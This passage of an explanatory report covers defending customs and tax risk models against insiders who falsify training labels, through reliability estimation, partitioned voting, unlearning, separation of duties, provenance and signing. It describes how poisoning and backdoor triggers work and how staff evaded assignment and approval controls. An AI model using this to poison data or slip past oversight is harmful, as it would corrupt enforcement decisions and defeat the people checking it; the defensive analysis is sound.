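Some training methods allow for labelling errors by estimating how reliable each labeller is. The program starts with a guess at the true results, such as the majority answer wherever several officers checked the same shipment. It estimates each officer's reliability from that guess, uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Labels from unreliable officers then count for less in training.

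These methods need overlapping checks. If one inspector handles all of a broker's shipments and records fraud in 2% of them, we can't tell from the records whether 2% are fraudulent and the inspector records them all, or 20% are fraudulent and the inspector records only a tenth of them.

Now suppose a second officer re-inspects all 200 shipments. The first officer recorded four frauds, the second records 20, and two shipments are on both lists. If neither officer invents frauds and their omissions are unrelated, these numbers are enough to estimate both officers' reliability:

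- The first officer recorded 2 of the second's 20 frauds, so the first officer's reliability is 10%.
- The second officer recorded 2 of the first's four, so the second officer's reliability is 50%.
- The estimated number of frauds is 4 / 0.10 = 40, which is the true number in the example.

Real estimates from counts this small would be very rough. The method also fails if the officers' omissions are related. If the broker pays both officers and they record the same four frauds, both will look perfectly reliable and the estimated total will be four.

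An inspector who protects one broker but reports honestly on everyone else may still look reliable on average. The program would then have to estimate reliability separately for each pair of broker and inspector, and most pairs would have few overlapping checks. If the service can do only a few re-inspections, it will probably learn more by focusing on suspicious pairs.

### Voting across separate models

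Another approach limits the influence of false records without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate partitions, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash, which is a fixed calculation on a record's contents, determines which partition the record goes into. If the hash ignores the label, changing one record's label can affect only one model.

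Suppose 16 models vote 12 to 4 to inspect a container. Corrupting one partition can switch at most one vote from inspection to release. With three corrupted partitions, the vote is still at least 9 to 7 for inspection, whatever false records those partitions contain. With four, it could be 8 to 8, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties.

For a vote of v to w, the number of corrupted partitions that the decision is certain to survive is

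(v − w − 1) / 2, rounded down.

This assumes that a tie goes to the losing side. The guarantee covers only whether the decision changes, so if the 12 models were wrong to begin with, it protects a wrong decision.

#### By record or by inspector

Assigning records to partitions individually would not help much against the corrupt inspector. The 36 false results would be spread across the 16 partitions, and each partition would have only a (15/16)³⁶, or roughly 10%, chance of receiving none of them. About 14 partitions would contain at least one false result, and the vote can tolerate only three such partitions.

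The basic guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single false record is enough to corrupt a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates a more precise guarantee by also considering how many false labels each model can withstand. This is unlikely to be enough to protect the decision here. On average, each partition would hold about two of the false results, but there would be only one correctly labelled fraud by this broker for every four partitions, so most of the models would learn that the broker is safe.

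The service could instead put each inspector's records in a separate partition. All 36 false results would then affect one model, and no three corrupt inspectors could overturn a 12 to 4 vote, however many records they falsified. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) makes a similar argument for separating data by source. Security then depends on the share of dishonest sources, not on how many false records they write. The argument is informal, and the paper notes that differences between honest sources make manipulation easier. Inspectors also differ, since one may see mostly clothing and another mostly machinery.

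Partitioning by inspector also cannot make up for a lack of honest inspections. If the friendly inspector handled all 200 of the broker's shipments, the other 15 models would have no records of this broker in their training data and would probably let its ordinary-looking shipments pass. Assigning inspectors at random is therefore as important as the voting.

#### The loss of accuracy

Each model learns from only part of the data, which reduces accuracy. With 16 partitions, a model in the broker example would have about 625 records, about 23 of them labeled as fraud. In Levine and Feizi's tests on 50,000 photographs, accuracy fell from 70% with 50 partitions to 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000.

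One version of the method assumes that only the labels can be false, so every model trains on all the pictures but uses the labels for only its own partition. Accuracy stayed at about 90% with either 50 or 250 partitions. A customs service has many unlabelled declarations, so it might benefit in the same way, though traders can falsify the declarations themselves.

Partitioning the training data may reduce accuracy less when the data are in tables and the number of partitions is modest. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) compared one random forest with 15 forests that each trained on a separate part of the data. With true labels, the single forest was 98.8% accurate on Android malware and the 15 forests were 97.7% accurate. On spam, the figures were 94.9% and 90.6%. With 35% of the malware labels flipped, the single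 forest scored 76.3% and the 15 forests 95.4%. But the researchers flipped labels at random, whereas a corrupt inspector would choose which ones to falsify.

Models that learn from links between records, as Singh and colleagues' customs model does, may lose more accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that simply splitting the labels of one linked dataset into 100 partitions reduced accuracy to just over 20%. A method that also used unlabelled records generally restored it to between 70% and 80%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead proposes using each small partition to help train several of the voting models.

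### Repair after discovery

Once the service has found false records, it needs to know which decisions they affected. Staff can correct the training set, train a new model and use it to rescore every declaration since the first false result. They can then compare the new scores with the old ones, provided the service has kept either those scores or the old model. If the new model would have selected a shipment that was released under the old one, auditors can follow it up through the importer's accounts.

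An investigation can also start from a bad decision and work back to its cause, for example when police find cocaine in a container that the model scored as safe. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can start from a single affected case, estimate which training records were responsible and retrain the model without them. A customs service could use these estimates to decide whose inspections to check first, but it should not treat them as proof against the officers who wrote the records.

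#### Removing records from boosted trees

In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove records from a boosted-tree model without retraining it from scratch. Their program keeps running totals for the possible rules at each branch. When someone deletes records, it subtracts their contribution from the totals and rebuilds a branch only if its current rule is no longer among the best.

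To test the method, the researchers planted a backdoor by setting a few features to fixed values and changing the labels, then deleted the altered records. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present.

| Dataset | Model without the backdoor | Model with the backdoor | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned digits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
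| Pen-written digits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letters | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Forest types | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Deletion brought all four models close to their unpoisoned state. The figures for forest types are probably high because the attacker's chosen answer was common in that dataset. The result is encouraging for decision-tree models, but Lin and colleagues knew exactly which records to delete. Full retraining was also quick in the same study, where CatBoost took about five minutes to train on 5.5 million records using a single processor thread.

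#### When some false records remain

Investigators may find only some of the false records. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then identified 80% of the manipulated records and retrained without them. This did not remove the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing repair methods get worse quickly when investigators have identified less than 80% of the records that need to be removed.

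The effect of correcting or removing only some of the false records depends on the kind of manipulation. In the broker example, correcting seven of the 36 false results would raise the recorded fraud rate to 11/200, or 5.5%, which is above the 5% inspection threshold. A backdoor can be harder to remove. If 50 records contain the trigger, all labeled "no fraud", and investigators remove 40, the remaining ten still have a recorded fraud rate of zero, and the model may learn from them to associate the trigger with "no fraud".

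Deleting false records also has a different effect from correcting them. If the service deletes all 36 false results, the broker's rate is still only 2.4%, just as if a data engineer had deleted the fraud records. If the service instead relabels them as "fraud", the rate returns to 20%. Label audits and unlearning methods that only delete records would therefore do little to repair this broker's history, even if they found every false result.

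Once the goods are gone, the service may know that some of the inspector's 196 clean results are false but not which ones. If it deletes all 196 and keeps the four fraud findings, the broker's recorded fraud rate becomes 100%, which would be unfair to any broker. If it deletes the four as well, the broker has no history, and ordinary-looking shipments still get through. So the service would have to inspect the broker's next shipments whatever their scores. If the broker kept smuggling at the same rate, honest officers who recognised every fraud would find about three fraudulent shipments in 15 inspections.

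## Dividing control among staff and outside bodies

Blind re-inspection can expose the corrupt inspector's 36 false results, but not if the inspector's friends choose which shipments to re-inspect. Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can complete and conceal a harmful change. Accountants have long relied on it. The clerk who writes a company's cheques, for example, does not also check them against the bank statement.

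US federal agencies apply the principle through NIST's catalogue of security controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the relevant control, which includes dividing functions among different people and ensuring that staff who manage access rights don't also manage audit functions. An administrator with both roles could give an accomplice access and then hide what the accomplice did. The control's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious acts "without collusion", so it offers much less protection against two people who work together.

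NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI. A discussion draft on predictive models, NIST (2026), proposes controls such as giving each user the minimum necessary access, restricting who can make changes, and reviewing logs. It assumes that the organisation already applies the catalogue's standard set for moderate-risk systems, which includes separation of duties. The draft's two examples are machine maintenance and recruitment, so an enforcement agency would have to work out how to divide its own work. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no later draft in October 2026. The project's title follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

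### A division for a large agency

A large customs service could divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Who approves or checks it | What the split makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a case | The targeting unit, using the model and rules | The audit unit, which draws the random checks itself | Exempting a client from every kind of inspection |
| Assigning the officer | A program that port staff cannot change | The audit unit, which compares assignments with cleared declarations | Buying a friendly inspector |
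| Recording the result | The assigned officer | A supervisor from another team, for any later correction | Rewriting old results |
| Approving training data | A data engineer prepares it | A data steward who neither inspects goods nor builds models | Deleting or relabelling one broker's records |
| Changing code, rules or thresholds | A developer or risk analyst | A qualified person from a different team | Adding a hidden exemption |
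| Releasing a model | An operations team, which installs it | A release manager who did not help build it | Installing a privately trained model |
| Auditing | Internal auditors with their own copy of the logs | An outside audit office | Letting suspects choose the evidence |

The data steward would compare the training set with the original inspection records, broker by broker. If an engineer had deleted the corrupt broker's 36 fraud records, the steward would find 164 declarations instead of 200. The comparison would not expose the inspector's false results, because the original records are false too. Stopping the inspector depends on the assignment of officers and on re-inspection.

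The same division of control applies to outside vendors. A vendor's developer can write an update, but the agency's operations team should install it after someone else has approved it.

### A division for a small agency

Suppose a customs service has 40 inspectors, one risk analyst and one IT technician. It cannot fill all the roles in the table, but it can still separate the most dangerous combinations:

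- Inspectors record results and cannot edit them afterwards.
- The analyst prepares the training data and proposes changes to the rules, thresholds and model.
- The head of operations approves those changes but has no access to make them.
- The technician installs approved versions and runs the program that assigns inspectors.
- An auditor from the finance ministry receives a daily copy of the logs, draws the random checks and re-inspections, and compares assignments with cleared declarations.

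The technician still has a lot of power, so the auditor's copy of the logs has to be kept where the technician cannot access it. The head of operations may also approve changes without understanding them. A simpler model would help, since an auditor can recalculate a model like Laporte's weighted average in a spreadsheet. Two small agencies could also review each other's changes, but each would have to trust foreign officials with its targeting rules.

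### How much a second approver helps

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only if two people agree to it. The chance that both are corrupt is

P(first is corrupt) × P(second is corrupt, given that the first is).

Suppose each of two approvers has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If the second has a 50% chance of being corrupt when the first is, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%. Among 400 pairs, both approvers would be corrupt in one pair on average in the first case and ten in the second. With only one approver per decision, an average of 20 out of 400 decisions would have a corrupt approver, so in the second case adding another approver only halves the risk.

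People who share an office are unlikely to be independent of each other. One may recruit the other, a manager may pressure both, or the same smugglers may threaten both. Corruption may also be much more common than 5%. In an average half-year at Toamasina, 10 of the 16 inspectors belonged to at least one suspicious pair with a broker. If all ten were corrupt, the chance that two inspectors picked at random were both corrupt would be 10/16 × 9/15, or 37.5%. A second approver from another city or ministry would help more than one from the same port.

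Who picks the second approver also matters. If a corrupt analyst can choose among 20 colleagues, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one will cooperate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a computer picks at random, the chance is 5% per request. But an analyst who can withdraw and resubmit a request gets a new draw each time, and 14 draws raise the chance to 51%. The software should therefore send a resubmitted request to the same approver.

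Inattention may be a bigger problem than collusion. Suppose honest approvers wave through 30% of harmful changes because they are busy or trust the colleague who asked. A corrupt analyst's change then passes with probability

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.30) = 0.335,

of which collusion contributes only 0.05. An agency can estimate its own figure by submitting a few harmful changes as a test, in a copy of the system, and counting how many get approved.

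Reviewing ten changes a week at half an hour each takes about 260 hours a year, or roughly a seventh of one full-time job. Finding a qualified reviewer can be harder than finding the time. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that the tax agency's research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI, and that officials had no plan for closing the skills gaps. If only one person who understands a model remains, whoever provides the second signature on a change to its code can do little to check it.

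### Random assignment and rotation

The best evidence for random assignment comes from Toamasina, where suspicious pairings almost disappeared when an outside firm took over the assignments, until IT staff found a way around it. Random assignment limits how much one corrupt inspector can hide for a broker, which may explain why brokers would pay to avoid it. For the broker with 40 frauds in 200 declarations, one corrupt inspector among 16 would receive about 2.5 of the frauds. Hiding 90% of those would lower the broker's recorded fraud rate only from 20% to about 19%.

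Random assignment can waste expertise, since an inspector who knows what machine parts are worth may get a container of shirts. The agency can instead draw at random from the officers who know the goods, but if only two officers know chemicals, a chemicals smuggler has only two people to bribe.

Rotation moves staff to a new post after a fixed time. It limits how long one corrupt arrangement can last, but the transferred officer can make new arrangements elsewhere and the successor may accept the old one. Rotation makes most sense for jobs that a computer cannot reassign every day, such as IT administrator, risk analyst or port manager. There is weak evidence for this from Toamasina, where transferring inspectors did not stop the steering, most of which apparently happened inside the IT system.

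Compulsory leave is a cheaper alternative for specialists who would be hard to replace. For two weeks a year, the agency disables the person's accounts and someone else does the work. This might stop or expose a scheme that needs regular attention, like the one in which staff kept switching off an automatic message, but a backdoor would keep working.

### Urgent changes

Two-person approval is sometimes too slow. If police learn at midnight that a ship arriving at dawn is carrying cocaine, one analyst should be able to add its containers to the inspection list without waiting for a second person. Adding inspections is less dangerous than removing them, so an agency could let one person add an inspection immediately but always require two people to approve an exemption or a release.

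An analyst could still abuse the faster emergency route to harass a trader's rival. Emergency selections should therefore expire after a few days unless a second person renews them, and someone outside the targeting unit should review all of them afterwards. The agency should also count emergency selections, because if they make up half of all changes, two-person approval is in effect optional.

### Reports from colleagues

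Colleagues may notice a scheme long before an auditor does, as one inspector at Toamasina apparently did. But a complaint achieves little if it goes to people who profit from the scheme, as it might have in Guatemala.

These cases suggest that whistleblowers need a way to report outside their own chain of command, though the cases don't show how often such reports succeed. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious. A customs service can respond to a report by re-inspecting the suspected broker's next shipments blind. This takes about 15 checks, and the service doesn't have to accuse anyone or reveal who complained.

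### Secret rules and outside checks

An agency cannot publish everything about its targeting. If the shirt importer knew the weights and the 0.02 threshold, it could work out which broker, tariff code or country of origin would lower its score to 0.019. In *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society, accepts that the IRS describes its AI only in general terms to avoid giving taxpayers "a map to the audit minefield", but criticises the agency for disclosing less than it used to.

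Secrecy does little to stop insiders, who may already know the rules. It can even help them, because smugglers will pay more for information they cannot get elsewhere, and fewer people can notice a suspicious exemption. But every outside auditor who sees the rules could also leak them.

The agency can avoid most of this conflict by giving auditors and the public different access. A few vetted auditors can see the rules, code and exemption lists on the agency's premises. The public can see totals, such as how many exemptions and overrides staff made and how much fraud the random checks found. Smugglers would learn little from those figures, but the public could notice a sudden rise in exemptions and question it.

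An auditor who starts from an agency's list of its AI uses will miss whatever staff left off it, and at the IRS both the internal and published lists have been incomplete. In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 active uses of AI internally. GAO reports that it had marked 65 of them as sensitive, as research exempt from publication, or both. Only 25 of the other 61 appeared individually in the inventory that the Treasury published the following January. The internal list also omitted several AI tools that contractors provided to help build criminal cases.

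### What auditors have found

TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined IRS models that help choose whom to audit. The IRS had tested the models before introducing them but had no adequate process for checking whether they worked better than the older methods. One model had helped select corporate returns since March 2021, yet the responsible division had no specific data on the results of those audits, so it could not easily notice if the model began to favour someone. The public version of TIGTA's report has several passages blacked out, including one about this model after its introduction.

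Australia's national audit office found similar gaps. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) reports that the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in use in May 2024. The tax office had not clearly defined who should test, review and approve a model. Auditors found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for the 14 models introduced since July 2023. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a common approach to monitoring by December 2026.

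Neither audit was designed to detect falsified records. Both mainly examined procedures and performance, and the Australian auditors wrote that they were still building the skills to test how AI tools operate in practice. In ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*, they have since listed a possible further audit prompted by the tax office's own concern about misuse of data. The tax office describes this risk as unlawful or inappropriate use of data, which is a different problem from a tax auditor entering a false result.

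Customs services need similar checks. According to Freight News' *ICC and WCO release trade facilitation recommendations for enhanced integrity at borders*, the World Customs Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce warn that digital systems are still open to data manipulation and internal corruption, and recommend regular audits. Those audits should cover how staff use the system as well as the written policies, because an outside auditor spotted the warning signs at Toamasina by examining how staff used the system.

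Agencies also use software to monitor their own staff. GAO describes two IRS systems that monitor for unusual activity by internal users and refer it to officials for review. These systems might flag an analyst who opens hundreds of unrelated files, but they would probably miss a bribed inspector who enters "no fraud" in an assigned case, because making such entries is a normal part of the job.

### Legal duties in the United States

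Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, contains the main US rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for enforcing trade restrictions or controls on shipping, or for law-enforcement risk assessments of individuals. The memorandum has no such presumption for tax audit selection, so the IRS has to apply the general definition.

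For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and let people appeal where appropriate. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. This separates some duties, but it is weaker than two-person approval because the official can sign despite the reviewer's concerns.

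The memorandum has two important gaps on insider manipulation. It does not count systems that follow only hand-written rules as AI, so it may not cover an analyst's blacklist or exemption list. Its definition of AI risk also excludes the security of training data, which it leaves to the general federal rules on information security. Those rules require agencies to apply NIST's controls, including separation of duties.

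Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some agencies had complied, while the Department of Energy had reclassified two uses so that the requirements no longer applied. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the US customs service, had published no update. One of the few waivers that FedScoop found in use removed the requirement for independent review.

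Under Vought's rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a specific system, but must give written reasons, report the waiver to the White House within 30 days and recertify it every year. Homeland Security's revised directive, in effect since September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a critic who objects that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so any that cover practices the White House requires should still need annual recertification, but one official's decision may be enough to waive the department's other rules.

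### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. A bribed inspector has authority to enter results and is not obviously a third party, although the broker who pays the bribe may be one. A regulator could read the training data requirement more broadly, since it does not repeat the limit to third parties.

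This rule probably does not cover most customs and tax models. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending, and border systems that assess the risk posed by a person entering the EU. A model that scores containers does neither. According to the Act's preamble, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that a customs service used to investigate individuals for smuggling could still fall under the law enforcement category, because the classification depends on the system's purpose as well as on which agency owns it.

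The Act also has a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border uses where it would be disproportionate. Police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which certain authorities can see. This allows some outside checks while keeping the entries secret from the public.

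None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* includes law enforcement and border management among those uses. Systems already in service may have longer, since the Act's original text gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030.

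## Tracking where data and models came from

Separation of duties works better if an agency can find out later who did what. That requires provenance, a record of where data or a model came from, who changed it and when. Suppose the corrupt inspector opens one of the broker's containers, finds undeclared shoes and enters "no fraud" on a tablet. Months later, a developer uses that entry to train a model. A thorough provenance system would record the following.

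| Step | What the system records |
|---|---|
| The inspector enters the result | Declaration number, result, officer, device and time |
| A clerk corrects the container's weight two days later | Earlier weight, new weight, reason, clerk, approving supervisor and time |
| A data engineer builds the training set | Dataset version, records included, records left out and why, and version of the selection program |
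| A data steward approves the training set | Steward, time and exact version approved |
| A developer trains the model | Dataset version, code version, software libraries, settings and random numbers |
| A release manager approves the model, and operations staff install it | Approver, installer, time and exact model file |
| The model scores a new declaration | Model version, features, score and inspection channel |

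*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists similar items for the training step and also asks for the history of every change to the model. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes provenance as underused in machine learning, so few projects are likely to keep such a complete record. One remedy is to make the record compulsory. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European research platform that builds provenance into the process for publishing a model. An agency could similarly refuse to install any model whose record has gaps.

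### Hashes, signatures and logs

Someone who can edit a record can often edit its history too, so the history needs protection of its own.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. But anyone who alters a file can also calculate its new hash, so the agency has to protect the original hash.

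To create a digital signature, the signer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters the file afterwards, the check fails.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry.

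A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many records into one, called the root. Take four inspection results, numbered 1 to 4, in which only record 2 has the label "fraud". A toy hash can show how the tree works. For each record, keep the last two digits of

7 × record number + 32 × label,

where the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. To join two hashes, keep the last two digits of

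3 × left hash + 7 × right hash.

Now suppose someone changes record 2 to "no fraud".

| | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 07 | 07 |
| Record 2 | 46 | 14 |
| Record 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Record 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Records 1 and 2 joined | 43 | 19 |
| Records 3 and 4 joined | 59 | 59 |
| Root | 42 | 70 |

An auditor who had kept only the number 42 would know that something had changed. With a copy of the original tree, the auditor could follow the altered hashes down to record 2. The toy hash would be easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible roots, while SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶.

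The tree also lets the auditor check a single record quickly. To confirm that record 2 belongs to the original tree, the auditor needs only the record, the hash of record 1 (07) and the joined hash of records 3 and 4 (59). The number of extra hashes grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, so checking one record in a training set of two million declarations would require about 21.

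### One proposed signing scheme

Dahme, who tested false labels on vehicle sounds, also proposed a defence in which each stage of the process signs its output before the next stage uses it. Once the features are ready, a program builds a hash tree in which each leaf covers a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound and feature files. The tree's root hash can be stored in an append-only log. Before training starts, the program recalculates the root and stops if it differs from the original. In customs, each leaf could cover the declaration number, inspection result, inspector's name, features and any X-ray image.

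This would catch a data engineer who relabelled the broker's frauds after the steward had signed the training set. But Dahme goes too far in writing that the design eliminates the trust both of the paper's attacks exploit. The attackers in the paper include malicious insiders and compromised labelling companies, who could enter false labels before anyone builds the tree. The tree would then prevent anyone without signing rights from correcting those labels.

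Dahme chose the signature standard ML-DSA-65, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The worry is that someone could collect signed records today and forge backdated ones once a quantum computer can break ordinary signatures. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem ML-DSA relies on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack on the current standard needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical.

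The review group still recommends using the highest security level that each application can support and making it easy to replace one signature method with another. ML-DSA-65 is the middle of three levels, and an agency that signs a few datasets a day could easily use the highest. The agency could also deposit each root with an outside body. A forger who later broke the signature would then still have to produce a false dataset with the same root.

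### Tools that companies already use

An agency would not have to build all of this itself. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard for listing the hash of every file in a bundle and signing the whole list. The bundle can include datasets and settings as well as the model. Organisations can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

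With Sigstore, a developer or a training program proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log then records the signing. If someone monitors the log, it can expose a rogue insider who releases models as if the company had signed them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop such releases, though the log itself doesn't block them.

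NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs uploads automatically with the uploader's identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM signs its Granite language models, although its *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental.

Dataset signing is less advanced than model signing. Sigstore described it as a future extension when it launched version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, showed how one signed list could cover both datasets and models. *Sentry* (2025) presents a research system that authenticates both.

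The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* distinguishes three levels of maturity. At level 1, an organisation signs the model file. At level 2, linked signatures show which other models and components the model depends on. At level 3, software checks signed statements about the model against the organisation's policies. A customs service would need at least level 2, with datasets included, to find which models were trained on a false inspection result.

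NVIDIA, Google and IBM distribute models to other people, who want to know that a download is genuine. An agency guarding against insiders has a harder problem, because insiders have valid signing keys.

### What official guidance recommends

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies recommends most of these techniques. It calls for a signed, append-only record of data changes, so that no single party can secretly manipulate the data. The original data should be signed, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Staff should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

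The guidance mentions insider threats only in its advice on protecting data after intake. It recommends cross-checking facts and analysing sources, which could expose a false entry, but does not specifically address staff who are authorised to write the labels.

The NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and an abrupt one from an attack. This advice could mislead a customs service, because an inspector who falsifies one result a week would produce a gradual change.

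*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests access controls, data cleaning and validation, and records that attest to a dataset's origin and integrity. For repair, it describes poison forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the training records responsible.

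The taxonomy sorts attackers by what they control rather than by their jobs, so it covers someone who controls labels, but it does not discuss authorised insiders as a separate problem. The phrase "Insider Threats" appears only in a diagram of a model's life cycle, in a list of topics that the diagram leaves out. The taxonomy's real poisoning cases involve outsiders who manipulated Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process, but customs inspectors already have some of that control.

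### A genuine record can still be false

Provenance shows who wrote a record and whether anyone changed it later, but not whether it was true when the officer wrote it. In the case of the undeclared shoes, every check passes even though the container held undeclared goods. The inspector's signature is valid, the hashes match, the steward approved the right dataset and the release manager installed the right model.

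Research on other uses of provenance finds the same limit. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* proposes a hash-linked training log and specifies that the log shows that the records are intact, not that the training was correct. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers proving how a language model was trained, calls such verification "hollow without credible claims about the data".

A signed false record may be worse than an unsigned one if managers take the valid signature as evidence that the result is accurate. The agency still needs blind re-inspection, archived scans and later audits to find out what was in the container.

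### What the records make possible

#### Attribution

Once a second check exposes a false result, provenance records show who entered it and what else that officer entered. Several defences depend on this information. For example, a customs service cannot estimate each inspector's reliability, or train a separate model on each inspector's records, if the training data does not identify which inspector entered each result.

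#### Missing records

Suppose the inspection system recorded 300 results in a week. If the training set contains 288 of them and the engineer has documented reasons for leaving out the other 12, all 300 are accounted for. If it contains only 280, eight records are missing without explanation. The same kind of comparison between two systems exposed the withheld declarations at Toamasina.

The service should compare declaration numbers and hashes as well as totals, because the engineer could delete eight frauds and add eight invented clean records without changing the total. The inspection system should send its own count and hash tree root to the auditor before the engineer receives the data. If the engineer builds the tree after deleting records, the smaller dataset will still have a valid root.

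#### Reproducible training

If an agency has kept the dataset, code, software libraries, settings and random numbers, someone else can repeat the training and compare the result with the installed model. Matching files are strong evidence that the installed model came from the approved inputs. A mismatch may be innocent, since some programs give slightly different results on different machines. The person who repeated the training should then compare the two models' scores on the same declarations, including those of traders who might benefit from a change to the model.

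The random numbers used in training also matter for security. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on neural networks in which someone manipulates the randomness in training to make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. A developer who can choose the random numbers could try many and keep the model that best protects a client. Someone else should therefore choose them, after the developer has fixed the rest of the training setup.

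When a model takes a long time to train, reviewers can check it by repeating only part of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits in advance to the data, the starting model, the training rules and the order in which the program uses the data. Reviewers later replay randomly chosen stretches of the training. This saves time, but it can miss tampering. If a developer tampered with one stretch out of 100 and the reviewers replayed ten, they would have only a 10% chance of replaying the altered one. Decision-tree models rarely take so long to train that reviewers need this shortcut.

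Repeating the training would expose a model that an insider had trained privately and swapped in, but not a backdoor in the approved training data, because the retrained model would learn the same backdoor.

#### Faster repair

Suppose the service confirms in June that an inspector has been falsifying results since January. Its records show that dataset versions 8 to 12 contain those results and that developers trained three models on those versions. They also show which declarations each model scored. Staff can correct the data, retrain the models and start rescoring the affected declarations that day. Without these records, the service might have to treat every model trained since January as suspect. The SciPy talk proposed this kind of search to find the models trained on a poisoned dataset.

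### Stolen logins

A signature proves that someone used a particular key, but not that the key's owner did. In the second Rotterdam case, investigators found that someone had used the customs officer's login to release a container. Colleagues may share passwords to save time, and a corrupt officer can claim that somebody else used the account.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates limit what a thief can do with a stolen certificate. They help less if the thief has the officer's password and can request new ones. A physical security key makes this harder, and the service can compare signing times with duty rosters and building access records. It could also send officers a daily list of the results entered under their names so that they could notice and report false entries. Corrupt officers would have no reason to report entries they had falsified themselves.

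### Administrators who control the log

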